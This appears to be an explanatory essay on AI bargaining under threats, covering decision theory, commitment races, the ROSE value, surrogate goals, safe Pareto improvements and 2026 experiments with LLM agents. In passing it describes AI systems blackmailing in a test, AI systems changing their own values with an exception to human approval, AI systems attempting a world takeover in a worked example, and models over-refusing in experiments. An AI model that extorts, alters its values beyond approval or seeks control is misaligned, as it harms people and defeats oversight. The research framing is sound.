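Functional decision theory reaches the same answer for a different reason. The threatener decided what to do by predicting what the hospital system's decision procedure would produce. The system's choice now and the threatener's earlier prediction both depend on that procedure. If it produces a refusal, the threatener should have predicted that and never sent the message. Samin calls this kind of reasoning logical decision theory.

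A policy of refusing threats can be a good one even if it sometimes turns out badly. It has turned out badly here, because the threat came anyway and refusing will now lose the hospital system 80 instead of 39. But suppose threateners always threaten systems that concede, and only mistakenly threaten systems that refuse. Refusing is then the better policy for the hospital system as long as such mistakes happen less than 39/80 of the time, or just under half.

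An agent can get this protection without giving up causal decision theory. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a causal reasoner can bind itself in advance to a policy that will influence how others treat it. If the hospital system expected threats and the threatener would see its commitment in time, causal decision theory would recommend committing to refuse. The theories' recommendations differ when the system had no such opportunity before it was threatened.

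It is also uncertain whether AI systems would reason in the updateless way. DiGiovanni sees no clear pressure that would select for it, and cites work by Bell and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Under some assumptions, one family of these methods can settle only on the choice that causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a being that predicts your decision. Logical decision theory also seems to lack a formal version from which anyone can derive the refusal. When a commenter asked Samin for one, another commenter recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

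### Threateners that commit first

A threatener might commit itself to carrying out a threat because it expects hospital systems to concede, then discover that the one it threatened never does. If the program that carries out the threat can't be stopped, the patients die. A policy of refusing would have prevented the threat only if the threatener had known about the policy and taken it into account before committing itself.

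DiGiovanni made this objection in reply to a reader of his *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), who suggested that smart agents would solve the problem by following Samin's policy. He agreed that it makes no sense to commit to threatening someone you know will refuse, but said the threatener might have committed while expecting the victim to use some other policy.

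The threatener wouldn't have to be very wrong about its victims to do this. If p is the chance that the victim concedes, the threat pays when

39p − 2(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be greater than 2/41, or about 4.9 per cent. A threatener that expects 19 victims in 20 to refuse still comes out very slightly ahead. So if threateners can't tell one hospital system from another, a few that concede are enough to make it worth threatening all of them, including those that will refuse.

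A victim that refuses every threat hopes that threateners will take this into account and leave it alone. A threatener can reason the same way and carry out its threats even against victims committed to refusing, hoping that victims will anticipate this and give in. As DiGiovanni puts it, a victim that won't adjust its policy to its opponent's shouldn't be confident that the opponent will adjust to it. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are back in the game of chicken, where each driver decides before seeing what the other does. Each will drive straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and their beliefs about that may differ.

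Samin thinks the order of events shouldn't matter. A victim can decide not to treat an earlier commitment as a reason to concede. Committing early then gains the threatener nothing, so threateners that understand this won't bother. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* paraphrases Yudkowsky as saying that superintelligences will surely be clever enough to coordinate and avoid commitment races. The post agrees that they will probably solve many problems that look impossible to us, but doubts that this is the same kind of problem. How well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining, so two very capable systems with different histories could each have learned a method that worked well until they met.

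In the discussion of DiGiovanni's essay, another defender suggested that a system might read its opponent's code and see that the opponent would reject an excessive demand. DiGiovanni replied that this argument also works in reverse, because a victim might read the threatener's code and see that the threatener would carry out the threat.

A commenter on Samin's post, who found the argument unconvincing overall, noted that potential targets might help themselves by cooperating with one another. If every hospital in a country publicly adopted the same policy of refusing, a threatener would have much less reason to hope that it had found one that would pay. The commenter thought other considerations might favour threateners. Reputation could help either side, since *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that a dispute's effects on later ones can point in both directions.

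Both sides accept that a threatener gains nothing by threatening a victim it knows will refuse. DiGiovanni even expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. They disagree about whether threateners will learn that the victim will refuse, and respond to that, before they commit. The payoff table can't settle this, because it doesn't show who learns what first or how similarly the two systems reason. Samin's case is convincing for systems that have dealt with each other often, or that can inspect each other before either commits. It is much weaker for an early encounter between systems from different developers, and with a threshold of 4.9 per cent, even a small doubt about the victim's policy could lead the threatener to go ahead.

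### Conceding just rarely enough

A victim can also concede some of the time without making threats profitable. Samin takes the idea from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, and explains it using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything.

A player who accepts any offer will get very low ones. Rejecting everything below $5 discourages low offers, but leaves the player with nothing whenever someone makes one anyway. Samin recommends accepting an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so on average it would make slightly less than the $5 it could have had from an equal split. For an offer of $1, the probability is slightly below 5/9. The proposer never gains by offering less than half, and the two players still make a deal more than half the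 time.

Samin also applies the rule to a version of chicken in which a crash has a payoff of -100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a fair arrangement gives each driver 2. Under the rule, you swerve 97 per cent of the time against a driver committed to going straight. That driver then gets 1.85 on average, less than the 2 they would have got by cooperating, and you crash in only 3 per cent of cases.

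In the hospital case, the threatener gets 0 if it makes no threat, so conceding is safe only if the threatener's average gain from a threat is slightly negative. If the threatener demands D and would lose c by carrying out the threat, the chance of conceding must stay below c/(D + c). The table shows this limit for two demands.

| Threatener's loss from execution (c) | Limit for a demand of 10 | Limit for a demand of 39 |
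|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 20.4% |
| 40 | 80% | 50.6% |

For the original threat, the hospital system could concede 4.8 per cent of the time and the threatener would still lose 0.03 on average, so it should not threaten at all. But if the threatener had already committed itself, the patients would die in more than 95 per cent of cases. The policy works so well in chicken because a crash is terrible for both drivers. When the threatener loses almost nothing by killing the patients, the victim can almost never concede without making the threat worthwhile.

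The victim also has to know what the threatener would lose. If the hospital system thought that c was 4 when it was really 2, it might concede 9 per cent of the time, and the threatener would gain by making threats. Samin advises a victim that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright, and one with partial information to concede only as often as it can be sure is safe.

If the threatener could send the same message ten times before acting, and the hospital system made a fresh random choice each time, the chance of at least one concession would be about 39 per cent and the threat would be worth about 14. So the system must choose once and keep to the result. In ordinary bargaining, this can mean rejecting a second offer that is better for a good reason, such as the other side having learned something new. One commenter raised this with Samin and doubted that any rule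 could allow for such cases without also letting the other side exploit it.

### A bargain that ignores invented threats

To use Samin's rule, a victim needs some idea of what outcome is fair. The coco value, which gives the threatener 39 in the hospital case, would be a poor choice because it rewards parties for finding worse things to threaten. Diffractor designed the ROSE value to avoid this.

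In the simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. Under the ROSE value, the first party gets exactly what it could get by doing whatever it likes best. The second party pays it just enough to choose the act that is best for the two of them together, and keeps the rest. In the hospital case, the threatener would prefer to do nothing if nobody were going to pay it. Doing nothing would get it 0, so the hospital system owes it 0. Inventing a crueller threat doesn't change this, even if the threatener could carry it out without losing anything.

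When both parties can act, Diffractor imagines each moving first in turn and averages the results. The hot-dog sellers from earlier are an example. She makes $1 on each hot dog and he makes $2, with 40 customers at the airport and 100 at the beach.

If she moves first, she would take the beach. He would make $100 by joining her and $80 at the airport, so she could pay him $20 to go to the airport and keep $80 herself. But together they earn more if she goes to the airport and he takes the beach, so he pays her enough to bring her total to $80 and keeps $160. If he moves first, he takes the beach. She would make $50 by joining him and $40 at the airport, so he pays her $10 to go to the airport and keeps $190. Averaged over the two orders, she gets $65 and he gets $175. The coco value gave her $95 because it also included compensation for the business he would lose if she went to the beach.

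Diffractor tested the idea by imagining that every party acquires buttons that destroy any amount of another party's utility without reducing the presser's own. Under the ROSE value, the buttons change nobody's payoff. But a threatener can still gain a little from a threat it would enjoy carrying out. The slightly spiteful threatener that would gain 0.4 by killing the patients would receive 0.4 to leave them alone. That is far less than 39, though it gives an agent some reason to acquire such a preference or pretend to have one.

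Diffractor has a proof that, in the simplest case, no other solution satisfies five plausible conditions. The general two-party version has less support. Diffractor acknowledged that the value resists only certain kinds of threats and may not be resistant enough. One difficulty is that "I will hurt you unless you pay" can be hard to distinguish mathematically from "I will help you if you pay".

If the parties can't pay each other in something like money, a game may also have several ROSE points. The parties will prefer different ones, so they still have something to fight over. Diffractor suggests treating this choice as a new bargaining problem and applying the same method again. Each round should narrow the disagreement until very little is left, though Diffractor hasn't proved that it does. A reader objected that one obstinate party could still threaten to wreck everything over the little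 that remains.

Even a unique solution would need other parties to accept it. A threatener that can get 39 by extortion has no reason to adopt a rule that gives it nothing. DiGiovanni is unenthusiastic about the search for better solutions of this kind because the search doesn't address a party's incentive to reject all of them. Victims could try to impose the ROSE value by refusing, or almost always refusing, to pay more than it awards. In the ultimatum game this would do little damage. If one player thinks $6 is its fair share and the other thinks an equal split is fair, they lose about one deal in six. But in the hospital case the threatener would consider 39 a fair payment and the victim would consider 0 fair, so they would fail to agree about 95 per cent of the time.

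### Changing victims or changing threateners

Everything so far concerns how victims behave. Developers could instead try to build AI systems that are less willing or less able to make threats. Baumann compares the two approaches in *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* and argues that, until we know more, we should consider them about equally important.

His analogy is with soldiers in a war. If you add up the number of people each soldier can be expected to kill, you get the expected number of deaths, and you get the same total if you add up each soldier's chance of being killed. So for a soldier picked at random, keeping him from killing is worth as much on average as keeping him from being killed, even if a few soldiers do most of the killing. Every executed threat likewise involves one threatener and one victim, so for an AI system picked at random, the harm from its threats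 against others should on average equal the harm from others' threats against it.

The argument depends on the random choice. Baumann suspects that AI systems whose goals conflict with ours may be more likely to extort others, and that we would have less influence over them. If a few such systems make most of the threats, preparing the victims may be more useful. But if future AI systems can work out for themselves how to respond to threats, it may be better to focus on prevention, for example with tripwires that detect when a powerful system starts to make a threat. Baumann's symmetry also doesn't account for how hard each kind of change is to make. Anthropic has already trained its models to stop blackmailing in at least one test, but nobody seems to have shown that a model can reliably keep to a policy of refusing threats under pressure.

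The two approaches can also reinforce each other. Suppose 30 per cent of victims give in to a demand for 39. A threatener that would lose 2 by carrying out the threat makes about 10 on average, so it threatens everyone. If it would instead lose 40, perhaps because investigators can trace the attack to its owner, it would lose about 16 on average, so it makes no threats. Better tracing would therefore let refusal deter threats even when many victims still give in.

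This assumes that the prospect of punishment influences the threatener, but the threatener might have its own policy of ignoring threats. Samin accepts that prison would still prevent crimes by confining offenders, but thinks that punishment meant only to deter wouldn't work on smarter agents. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a state has an interest in following through and that a sensible person will take this into account. If Samin is right, a world full of systems that never give in would have less extortion, but its hospitals would also find it harder to deter tampering with their ventilators. Physical barriers and backups don't weaken deterrence in this way.

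### Who bears the cost of refusing

Baumann calls both the threatener and the victim "responsible" for an executed threat because either could have prevented it, but he adds that he doesn't mean the victim is morally to blame. The hostages couldn't have prevented it. When the hospital system refuses and the threatener follows through, the patients die, while the system's loss is only the 80 entered in a table.

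The patients' interests can also differ from those of the system that protects them. Suppose again that threateners always threaten a system that concedes, and that one in a hundred of these threats kills the patients anyway because the program misfires or the threatener breaks its word. If only the patients' survival counts, a policy of refusing is safer when fewer than one threatener in a hundred ignores it. The hospital system would refuse even if almost half of threateners ignored the policy, because it also counts the processors it would lose by conceding. If 20 per cent ignored the policy, refusing would still be best by the system's figures, but it would kill twenty times as many patients as conceding.

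This comparison is too favourable to conceding in two ways. The hospital system may need the processors to treat other patients, and the threatener may use them to attack another hospital. A refusal that discourages the next threat benefits people elsewhere, but the patients it harms never agreed to the policy. One of Samin's readers asked how anybody could announce a policy of conceding at random without getting into trouble for gambling with lives, but always refusing also gambles with lives, only less visibly.

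Because other people's lives are at stake, the hospitals' directors would probably want to be able to overrule the system. But a threatener that knew this would expect them to give in once the ventilators were about to stop, and would send its threat to them. The policy deters such a threatener only if nobody can override the policy. But then, if the threatener had committed itself to carrying out the threat before it learned of the policy, nobody could save the patients by giving in.

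## Redirecting threats to something harmless

If a threatener targets what its victim most disvalues, the hospital system's designers could try to make the system dislike some harmless event as much as it dislikes patients dying. The threatener could then put the same pressure on the system by threatening to cause that event. If the system refused and the threatener followed through, no patients would be hurt.

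Baumann illustrates the idea with Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. To prevent this, she changes her own preferences so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across to exist. If this works, Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

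Baumann called the added goal a surrogate goal. People can't easily change what they care about, although he suggests that some people's fury at the burning of a flag may work a little like a surrogate goal. It would be more realistic to give an AI system such a goal, perhaps from the start. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in his 2017 post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

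### What changes for the patients

Suppose the hospital system's surrogate goal is to prevent a threatener from burning the threatener's own money. The system minds the burning of a certain sum exactly as much as the patients' deaths. Its designers choose the sum so that the threatener would lose 1.9 by burning it, slightly less than the 2 it would lose by switching off the ventilators. The earlier formula, L − c, gives 78.1 for the threat to burn money and 78 for the threat to the patients, so the threatener prefers to threaten to burn the money.

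The effect is clearest in the earlier model where the system could disvalue the patients' deaths by anything from 0 to 80. Here, each system minds the burning of the money as much as its patients' deaths.

| | Threat to the patients | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's loss from execution | 2 | 1.9 |
| Best demand | 39 | 39.05 |
| Victims that refuse | 48.75% | 48.8% |
| Threatener's expected gain | 19.01 | 19.06 |
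| Patients die after a refusal | Yes | No |

Nearly half of the victims still refuse, but no patients die. The threatener does very slightly better than before, so it has no reason to object.

The other half of the victims still hand over their processors. A surrogate goal doesn't make extortion less profitable, and a malicious extortionist could use its gains to become more powerful. Baumann accepts this and says that part of the problem needs more work. A policy of never conceding, by contrast, protects the processors when it works, but the patients die when it fails.

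Baumann also describes a more ambitious version, in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something good. The hospital system might be given the goal of preventing large donations to medical research, so that a threatener would have to make one to punish a refusal. He thinks this version is especially brittle, partly because it is harder to stop the system from opposing such donations when no one is threatening it.

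### Keeping the new goal out of the way

A system that disvalues the burning of money might waste resources on preventing it when nobody is making a threat. Baumann's sphere avoids this because platinum spheres of exactly that size almost never occur. Another solution is to make the goal dormant, so that it applies only when someone burns money to carry out a threat. The system then has to recognise threats, which is difficult for the reasons discussed earlier.

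The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals at once by killing her. Even with separate goals, a threatener might threaten to violate both. In the hospital case, if the threatener killed the patients and burned the money, the system would lose 160 and the threatener would lose 3.9, a difference of 156.1. Threatening both is much better for the threatener than threatening the money alone, provided the system has enough to give.

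Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that a threatener can violate to any degree. Alice, for example, would mind a larger sphere more than a smaller one. If doubling the money burned doubled the hospital system's loss, the threatener could cause it a loss of 160 while losing only 3.8 itself. A threatener that wanted to raise the stakes would then threaten to burn more money instead of adding the patients to its threat.

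Baumann mentions a related proposal by Stuart Armstrong to limit how bad an agent can consider any outcome. This would make the largest threats less useful, but it might not redirect them. If the hospital system's disvalue for any outcome were capped at 30, threatening the patients would still score higher than threatening the spare equipment (28 against 26) because harming the patients is easier.

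### Getting the threatener to believe it

If Bob thinks the sphere is a trick, he will threaten Alice's life as before. She would be no worse off than without the surrogate goal, since she still wants to live and would respond as usual.

Alice would struggle to prove that her goals have changed. After the change, she would also have a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows about the sphere can use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks she could more easily announce the change before making it. For AI systems, he hopes that threateners will be able to check a surrogate goal by simulating the victim, or that designers will make their systems' goals visible to everyone.

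Without such tools, a threatener has to judge the victim's values from its behavior. A hospital system that spends all day keeping patients alive gives plenty of evidence that it cares about them. If its surrogate goal never affects that work, its behavior gives no similar evidence that it cares about burnt money. Baumann recognises in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two requirements conflict here. The system could make its concern more convincing by devoting some resources to preventing money from being burnt, but that would leave fewer for patients.

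### Making the two threats equally attractive

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it leaves threats against the agent as attractive as before. If a surrogate goal made threats less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting it by targeting what the agents originally cared about. If it made threats more attractive, it would encourage extortion.

The platinum sphere would probably be a poor choice for the hospital system. A solid sphere would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, and few threateners could obtain that much platinum. Most would find it easier to threaten the patients. Burning money is more promising because the designers can vary the amount, but the right amount depends on how hard the ventilators are to attack, which may change with each software update. Baumann suggests a rule that assigns a different surrogate to each situation, so that threatening the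 surrogate stays about as attractive to the threatener as threatening the patients.

A surrogate goal may not redirect a threat when several parties care about the same hostages, as the hospitals' directors and the patients' families do. If only the hospital system minded burnt money, a threatener might still do better to threaten the patients. It would certainly threaten them if the directors could order the system to hand over the processors, because the system's surrogate goal wouldn't make the directors afraid of burnt money.

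If everyone concerned could adopt a surrogate goal, Baumann would want the surrogates to overlap in the same way as the original goals, so that parties would share a surrogate only if they shared a concern. He sees no obvious way to arrange this. Each party might also gain by choosing a surrogate that few others share, because fewer threats would then affect it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in a paper on bargaining through delegates, such as AI systems that act for their owners. They called their proposal a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off and somebody better off, and it is safe if it does so whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. Nobody therefore has to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

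DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, express the definition mathematically. Let p be the strategies that all the parties would use, and let U(p) be the resulting payoffs. A safe Pareto improvement is a rule f that turns p into new strategies f(p) such that

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

for every party and every possible p, with at least one party strictly better off for some p. They give the example of two parties that would otherwise fight a war over some territory. The parties could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither gives up any expected territory, and nobody has to fight.

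A surrogate goal is approximately a safe Pareto improvement if the threatener responds to it as intended. The victim gives in as often as before, the threatener loses slightly less by carrying out its threat, and the harm falls on something that nobody originally cared about. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out in its April 2026 agenda that the victim only has to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary one, which doesn't require a new preference. If threateners doubt that it will be as likely to concede, the victim can compensate them for the risk by responding to a surrogate threat as it would to an ordinary threat that was somewhat harder to carry out.

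In simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agenda mentions single combat and counting coup as possible historical precedents. In counting coup, a practice among some Native American peoples, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

Simulated conflict would have helped the two systems in the earlier commitment race, whose fight over a resource worth 100 left them with 10 each. If they had agreed in advance to let a simulated fight decide who got the whole resource, and each was equally likely to win, each could have expected 50.

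### Demands of 50 and 80 per cent

Simulated conflict is one kind of renegotiation, in which the parties keep their original strategies but add a way to replace a bad result with a better one. In the agenda's main example, systems A and B negotiate over whose values a superintelligent successor will have. A plans to demand a 50 per cent share whatever happens. B plans to demand 80 per cent and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130 per cent, so B would trigger the device.

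With renegotiation, A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. But each adds that if the other is also willing to renegotiate and their demands clash, it will propose that both attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices. Since the proposals match, that is what happens. A system that finds the other unwilling to renegotiate goes back to its original plan.

The result is still a struggle for control of the world. It is better for both systems than the doomsday device, but they haven't settled their dispute, and people with no part in the negotiation could suffer badly. The advantage of this approach is that A and B only have to agree that one kind of failure is worse than another, whereas bargaining rules such as the coco value or the ROSE value require them to agree on what would be fair.

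### A proof for programs that can read each other

Even if renegotiation would leave both parties better off, each might refuse it for fear of weakening its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé examine when this fear is justified. In their model, the parties simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing an action. Each party picks the program it expects to do best given its beliefs about the other party, and those beliefs may be wrong.

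In the model's example, two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, while slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. Suppose each owner expects the other's program to give way to one that never compromises. Each will then submit a program that accepts only its owner's favourite slot, and they won't meet.

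A renegotiating program keeps its original strategy as a default. It first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too, then works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If that would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise the renegotiating program follows its default. Adding renegotiation can leave a party worse off only if the other program treats it more harshly for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if the parties are certain this won't happen, and choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way, each will be willing to use some form of renegotiation.

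But the parties may want different improvements. One assistant might propose slot 1 as the way out of the deadlock while the other proposes slot 2, which brings back the original disagreement. To deal with this, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept and adjust the set after reading the other's code. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap.

The main theorem concerns the lowest payoff a party could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off. In the scheduling example, this payoff is 1 for both owners. Under the theorem's assumptions, each party is willing to accept improvements that bring both up to this minimum, so the assistants at least meet in slot 3. Accepting these improvements is safe because they never give the other party more than it would get by conceding completely,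 so the other party has no reason to hold out for them.

The theorem assumes that each party is certain the other won't respond to such an offer by withdrawing outcomes the first party would have preferred. It also assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that the rule for choosing from the overlap is sensible. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the parties can't be guaranteed more than the minimum, because with some beliefs they will fail to improve on it.

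According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, unpublished work suggests that the parties may not have to commit at the same time. In its agenda, the Center also acknowledges a flaw in the published method, which offers the minimum to any program that renegotiates in the required way, even one that bargained more aggressively because it knew about the offer. The Center thinks a conditional offer would solve this but hasn't yet confirmed it.

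To apply the theorem to the hospital case, suppose the threatener demands processors worth 39. The threatener's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, and the hospital system's is to lose 39. Strangely, the hospital system could bring both sides to these minimums after refusing by destroying processors worth 39 so that nobody gets them. The threatener would end up with 0 instead of −2, and the hospital system with −39 instead of −80. The patients would survive if the hospitals could manage without the processors.

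However, the threatener would then lose nothing when a victim refused. Threats would be worth making if there were any chance of a concession, whereas before the threatener had to expect at least 4.9 per cent of victims to concede. It might therefore make many more threats.

### When safety makes the parties bolder

This problem also affects surrogate goals. The hospital system's designers don't themselves care whether a threatener burns its money. When it threatens to do so, they would lose 39 by conceding and nothing by refusing, so they will be tempted to make the system refuse. If threateners expected this, they would ignore the surrogate and threaten the patients.

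This can happen without anyone deliberately cheating. Hospitals whose systems happened to refuse more often would keep more of their processors, and other hospitals might copy them. The definition of a safe Pareto improvement compares the new strategies with the ones the parties would otherwise have used, but it may be unrealistic to expect those strategies to stay the same once everyone knows that conflict has become less dangerous.

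In the commitment race, replacing real fights with simulated ones would lead both systems to lock in their demands. When a clash meant a real fight, a system gained by locking in a demand for 60 per cent only if it thought its opponent was more than 75 per cent likely to be flexible. If a clash only means a simulated fight worth 50 to each side, locking in is worth 10 more than staying flexible, whatever the opponent does. Locking in does no harm if both systems accept the simulation, but if one refuses, they will have a real fight that more cautious demands might have avoided.

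The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its opponent had declined to take part in the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, and requires the agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known from the start that its opponent would decline. Suppose a system demands 60 per cent whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the opponent would decline. It meets the first condition but not the second. The agenda leaves open which condition opponents would insist on.

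One solution is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other decision about bargaining. The hospital system would then already disvalue the burning of money when it decided how to respond to threats, so it would have no reason to take such threats lightly. This could work for a system that makes all its own decisions from then on, but it is less convincing when people keep control. Oesterheld, whom the agenda quotes, gives the example of planning to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years. It would be a problem if he made many decisions differently in the meantime because he knew the AI would use surrogate goals. A hospital that replaces its software every few years would face the same temptation each time.

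Developers might also prevent surrogate goals by accident. The Center imagines a company that forbids its AI system from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone, and thinks this would add very little risk. That seems right only if the system can be trusted to tell a surrogate goal from any other change it might make to its values.

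### What the threatener knows and the victim doesn't

To set the sum of money correctly, a designer must know how hard it would be for the threatener to harm the patients. The threatener may have found an easy way into the ventilators that nobody else knows about. The designer could allow for this by making the surrogate threat much easier to carry out, but the threatener would then be in a stronger position whenever it used that threat.

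Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modeled this tradeoff. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these figures, and it threatens the surrogate if θ_S is higher. If p is the chance that it carries out its threat and T is the harm to the original goal, the surrogate saves the victim an average of

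p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

But a threatener that loses less by following through can also demand more. If the parties split the gains from agreement as in Nash's theory, and the victim is sure that the threatener will carry out the threat if refused, the victim's average loss of bargaining power is half the average amount by which θ_S exceeds θ_O, counting that amount as zero when θ_S is smaller.

The table applies Baumann's formulas to the hospital case, with T at 80 and a one in ten chance of execution. The calculation treats θ_S and θ_O as independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first column shows how much higher the average of θ_S is than the average of θ_O.

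| Average advantage of the surrogate | Chance that the threat moves | Average harm avoided | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 7.9 | 1.5 |

With these numbers, the surrogate goal is clearly worth having, although raising its advantage from 2 to 3 hardly helps. If threateners carried out only one threat in a hundred, the harm avoided would be a tenth as large, and the system would lose more than it gained by adopting a surrogate with an advantage of 2. Baumann concludes that for some values no surrogate goal is worth adopting, but that one may still be worthwhile when the threatened harm is very large. In the worst cases, a surrogate would therefore be most worth having, but some threats would probably still reach the original target.

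### Why start from the default?

Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. Even if everyone does better with a surrogate goal than with some default strategy, it doesn't follow that anyone should use one, because a party might do better still with a completely different strategy. For example, the hospital system would do better with a surrogate goal than by responding to threats against its patients as it does now, but it might do better still by convincing threateners that it never concedes.

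The agenda describes two possible answers. One is to look for an improvement that works whatever strategy a party starts from, including never conceding. DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this with renegotiation, which a party can add to any program it already planned to use. The other is to separate the decisions, so that a party adopts a surrogate goal before it chooses its bargaining strategy. A system that had done this could still decide never to concede. If a threatener defied that policy with a threat aimed at the surrogate, it would burn some money and the patients would live. But a threatener that expects every threat to fail has no particular reason to aim at the surrogate.

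### Whether a surrogate goal would last

Yudkowsky (2017) came to a similar idea through his worry about AI designs too close to one that could produce a fate worse than death. In *hyperexistential separation*, he imagines developers giving a system an exact description, V, of everything people value and telling it to maximize V. A system that minimized V would have almost the same design and would create the worst possible world, so a small mistake could be disastrous.

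A surrogate goal might make such a mistake less terrible. If a system cared more about preventing something meaningless, such as platinum spheres, than about preventing torture, then one that minimized its goals by mistake might make spheres instead of torturing people. But according to Baumann, Yudkowsky argued that this wouldn't work because the new goals aren't reflectively consistent, meaning a system that had them would want to change them. Once Alice really hates platinum spheres, she has the same reason to guard against threats to make them as she once had to guard against death threats. She could adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the spheres, or stop caring about spheres.

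Baumann replies that Alice could commit to making no further changes, for instance by also caring about keeping her present goals. He admits that this may not be entirely satisfactory, since she might later discover a good reason to change them. An agent that uses updateless decision theory wouldn't have to change its goals, so it would have no unwanted goal to remove. It would treat threats about spheres as seriously as death threats because that is the best policy for staying alive. This answers the objection for such agents, but, as DiGiovanni pointed out, AI systems may not be under any clear pressure to learn this sort of reasoning.

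### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld, Conitzer and three colleagues published *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, which reports what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wanted a language model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

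The researchers tried three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The third method used separate prompts for three steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Separating the steps matters because a model may be less willing to give in if it knows that the threat is only to burn money.

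To measure the error, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and estimated how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and to the surrogate threat after it. They then averaged the squared differences between these rates. An average of 0.001, for example, corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step method had a slightly larger one, and the simple prompt had a much larger one.

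The ranking was different for side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could keep money from burning, and checked whether the surrogate goal changed the model's decisions.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Approximate change in non-threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Poor | More than 10% |
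| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5% at most |

The three-step method has few side effects because a model that detects no surrogate threat handles the scenario as it normally would. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores didn't drop. On the whole, the researchers favour the three-step method. But it worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that they got usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

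In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest this is because, in the text models learn from, someone who threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. Other models seemed inclined never to give in. A model that treats all threats alike can't be used to test whether a surrogate goal works, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to discourage both habits. The results therefore don't measure how often these models would concede without that prompting. But a threatener has no reason to look for what a victim most disvalues if the victim gives in to pointless threats.

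The models are also old. The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, and the models they name date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models may be better at following an instruction to adopt a surrogate goal, or at recognising that burnt money doesn't hurt them. Real victims could also do more than accept or refuse. David, for example, could answer the rumours with his own advertisements, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

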